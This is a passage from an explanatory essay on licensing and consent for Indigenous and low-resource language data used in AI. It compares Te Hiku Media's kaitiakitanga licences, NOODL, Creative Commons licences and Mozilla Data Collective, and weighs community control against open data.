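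Te Hiku has refused to release the recordings openly. Lionbridge, an American company that supplied data to AI developers, reportedly offered $45 an hour for Māori speech, and Te Hiku turned it down. At that rate, the 300 hours from the competition would have brought in about $13,500, far less than the roughly NZ$13 million the New Zealand government is providing to Papa Reo over seven years from 2020. The public grant allowed Te Hiku to develop its own products. A community without such a grant would find it much harder to refuse a buyer.

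Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License* explains the refusal to simply open access to data. Most Māori and other Indigenous people may lack the resources to benefit from public data, so open access would allow others to colonise them digitally. The licence takes its name from *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Te Hiku remains the guardian of the Kaituhi service, and users remain the guardians of recordings they upload. They may not use the service to build Māori datasets or language models.

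Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* offers access to people whose intentions fit Māori customs and values. It also lets people who submit recordings decide whether Te Hiku may use those recordings to improve the system. Kukutai (2024) reports that the licence forbids surveillance, tracking and building Māori corpora. Te Hiku decides what fits Māori values, so a developer cannot tell from the text alone whether a project will qualify. According to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*, a New Zealand government lab adopted the licence as its default for Māori cultural content, with Te Hiku's permission.

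### Open licences, community licences and platforms

An open licence gives everyone the same permissions in advance. The most permissive option is CC0, a standard legal text from the organisation Creative Commons. *Terms of Care* (2026) explains that CC0 lets anyone use a dataset for any purpose without asking permission or giving credit. CC BY also allows commercial use but requires credit.

The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL), which Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino designed with colleagues for African language data, sets different conditions depending on where users are. Users in Africa and other developing countries must give credit and share any adapted version on the same terms. Users in high-income countries must also provide a benefit, chosen by the dataset's provider, before using the data. The benefit can be money, access to computers, training or a role in developing the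 system.

Mozilla Data Collective is a platform where the people who upload a dataset choose its licence. Mozilla Foundation (2026) reports that more than 190 organisations have shared over 600 datasets there, in more than 300 languages. Uploaders can also require people to request access, and can reject anyone whose plans they dislike.

| Arrangement | Who may use the data | Who is paid | Who can enforce the terms |
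|---|---|---|---|
| CC0 | Anyone | Nobody | Nobody, because there are no conditions |
| CC BY | Anyone who gives credit | Nobody | The copyright holder |
| Te Hiku's licences | Those whose purpose Te Hiku accepts | No fixed payment | Te Hiku, which can also cut off access |
| NOODL | Anyone, but users in high-income countries must first provide a benefit | The provider or community, in money or in kind | The provider |
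| Mozilla Data Collective | Anyone who meets the uploader's terms | The uploader, if there is a price | The uploader; Mozilla can close accounts |

NOODL does not generally forbid commercial use, and it sets its terms by location, which is only a rough guide to wealth. A Kenyan student at a British university would fall under the stricter terms. Tarkowski notes that they do not apply to China, which has some of the world's largest AI companies. Lelapa AI, a South African research lab, wanted to distinguish between Africa and everywhere else. *The Esethu Framework* (2025) describes the licence the lab developed, which leaves research unrestricted but allows only African entities to use the data commercially. Revenue from the dataset pays speakers to produce more data.

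The other arrangements don't guarantee that speakers are paid. On Mozilla's platform, if an uploader charges $1,000, the buyer pays $1,050 and the platform keeps the extra $50. If the uploader is a university or company, it can decide whether to share its $1,000 with the people it recorded. NOODL's designers recommend a "split sheet" that records each contributor's role and percentage share. Digital Humanities Now's *Resource* (2026) dates the launch of paid datasets on Mozilla's platform to 30 July 2026, so it is too early to tell whether many developers will buy them.

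Enforcement is the weakest part of every arrangement. A community cannot tell from a finished speech recogniser which recordings its developer used, and even if it finds out, a small organisation may be unable to afford a lawsuit abroad. Mozilla Data Collective's *Data Provider Terms of Use* (2025) made uploaders responsible for enforcing their own licences and did not oblige Mozilla to monitor users or act on an uploader's behalf. The terms also gave Mozilla exclusive hosting rights by default, so a community that wanted to host its dataset elsewhere as well had to opt out. These terms predate the platform's payment system and its move to a separate British company, so some details may have changed.

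Mozilla's platform also uses technical protections such as watermarks and identity checks. In Entrepreneur UK's interview *Who Gets to Own the Data That Builds AI?*, a representative of the platform acknowledges that these tools cannot completely rule out bad actors. Te Hiku is in a stronger position because it lets people use its recogniser without giving them the recordings. It can cut off a user who breaks the rules, which would not be possible if that user had downloaded the recordings.

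Copyright may also offer little protection where the law allows developers to copy works for AI training without permission, as Japan's has since 2019. In those places, a contract that users must accept before downloading the data could be more useful than a copyright licence, but it binds only those who accept it.

### The case for open data

Advocates of open data reply that restrictions can harm the people they are meant to help. If a company has to negotiate separately for each small language, it may leave some out. Local researchers with little money could also lose access to data they would otherwise get for free.

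Iceland is good evidence for the concern that demanding payment or shared control could deter companies from supporting a language. It published its data under open licences, and most foreign companies were willing to add Icelandic only if it was cheap and easy.

Masakhane's volunteers used JW300, a collection of Jehovah's Witnesses texts, to build some of the first translation systems for many African languages. They then learned that the publisher's terms prohibited this kind of use, and the publisher refused permission. The owner was a religious organisation, not a language community, and a licence like NOODL would have let African researchers continue. The case still shows how much a small research group can depend on a single dataset, and how easily an owner's refusal can stop its work.

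Open data has helped local developers as well as foreign ones. Volunteers have recorded more than 2,000 hours of Kinyarwanda for Mozilla's Common Voice, which releases its recordings under CC0. Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan company that organised much of the recording, has used the data in its own speech technology. NVIDIA trained a Kinyarwanda speech recogniser on the same data and released the model for others to use. Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Data Collective redefines how AI data Is created* (2025) describes a chatbot built with Common Voice data that helps women in the Democratic Republic of Congo understand their land rights.

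Openness may still be unfair in some cases. Creative Commons, which publishes the most widely used open licences, reports concerns that CC BY and CC0 sometimes enable extractive practices with African language data. Marivate and colleagues call open licences essential for making the most of data, but warn that these licences can undermine community ownership. The evidence of harm is mostly these concerns and arguments about unequal resources. Nobody seems to have measured how often open language data has driven a local competitor out of business.

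Te Hiku's refusal did not keep Māori out of widely used models. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022 and trained on audio from the internet, included Māori. Jones told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that it was "concerning" to see a non-Māori organisation release a speech model that used the language. Te Hiku could control its own recordings, but OpenAI had enough other Māori audio to train Whisper without them.

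Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about 5 million speakers, has the same problem on a smaller scale. Lilian Wanzare led the first dataset released under NOODL, a collection of Dholuo speech. She also led the Kenyan part of African Next Voices, which includes Dholuo recordings that companies can use freely. A company in California that does not want to provide a benefit can use the African Next Voices recordings instead. According to Okorie, funders usually require the data they pay for to be released under CC0. Unless they change that rule, NOODL will give communities little bargaining power over data in the languages they fund.

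Few datasets use NOODL so far. Tarkowski knew of only the Dholuo dataset in April 2026, though *Mafoko* (2025) also adopted the licence for a collection of South African technical terms. Some groups set their own rules instead. *GhanaNLP Parallel Corpora* (2026) requires companies to get approval from the Ghanaian research group before any commercial use. Comparing how many people build on the two Dholuo collections over the next few years would show how much a community licence reduces a dataset's use, provided the comparison accounts for their different sizes.

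Restrictions matter most when a community holds nearly all the recordings of its language. A company could not easily replace them, so the community could demand favorable terms. If negotiations failed, however, the company's products would probably not support the language. A useful compromise would be for the community to publish a small test set and keep control of the training data. Anyone could then measure how well a model handles the language, but companies would still need permission to train on the other recordings.

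### Who can consent?

Speakers can consent to the use of their own voices, but it is much less clear who can consent on behalf of a language, and copyright does not settle the question. The Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre claimed copyright over palawa kani, a language it had reconstructed from historical records, and asked the Wikimedia Foundation to remove Wikipedia's article on it. The foundation refused, arguing that copyright cannot stop people from using or discussing an entire language. Community licences therefore cover particular recordings and texts, and a speaker who disagrees can make new recordings and release them under CC0.

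Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems* summarises a discussion in which Omino distinguished between language communities, which keep a language alive, and data communities, which create datasets. She called for communities to own data, not just consent to its use. In the Dholuo project, people who had helped create the dataset attended workshops and chose NOODL. This gave them much more say than most contributors get, but they were a tiny fraction of Dholuo speakers, some of whom live in Tanzania. They had a good claim to decide about their own recordings, but a much weaker one to decide for all Dholuo speakers.

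Even small communities disagree internally. Bird warns that "no community speaks with a single voice" and that an outsider can unwittingly side with one clan or gatekeeper against others. In the Lakota dispute, too, Standing Rock's council could not decide for the other reservations where people speak the language.

Not every language that crosses borders has an institution that can represent its speakers. Norway, Sweden and Finland each have an elected Sámi parliament, and the three parliaments run a joint language body, so a developer who wants to use Northern Sámi recordings has a legitimate body to ask. Fulani, which is spoken in many West African countries, has no comparable institution. The Kurdish government in Iraq can speak for people in its own region, but not for Kurds in Turkey. Letting national governments decide how the data is used would be worse in such cases, because Turkey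 would then control Kurdish data after restricting the language for decades.

For a large language with many independent publishers and speakers, informed consent and fair pay for each contributor are probably enough. Requiring approval from a single body would give that body power over people who never chose it. A small community has a stronger case for collective approval, because a recording that one speaker agrees to share can reveal a great deal about everyone else. This is especially true of recordings that contain ceremonies, family histories or the voices of identifiable people.

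Consent is harder to establish for old archives because many of the speakers have died, and those who agreed to a radio interview in 1985 could not have imagined AI training. *Respectful Handling of Data*, a university teaching page from BIOSCI 738, includes Māori data principles that call for stronger governance where consent is less clearly defined. For an archive like Te Hiku's, this could mean asking families or tribal representatives before each new kind of use.

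People who contribute recordings also need to be able to change their minds. Mozilla Data Collective's *Terms of Use* (2025) may require users who lose their accounts to delete the datasets they downloaded, depending on the licence. But deleting a recording does not undo its effect on a model already trained on it, and retraining a large model without one person's voice would cost far more than the developer paid for the recording.
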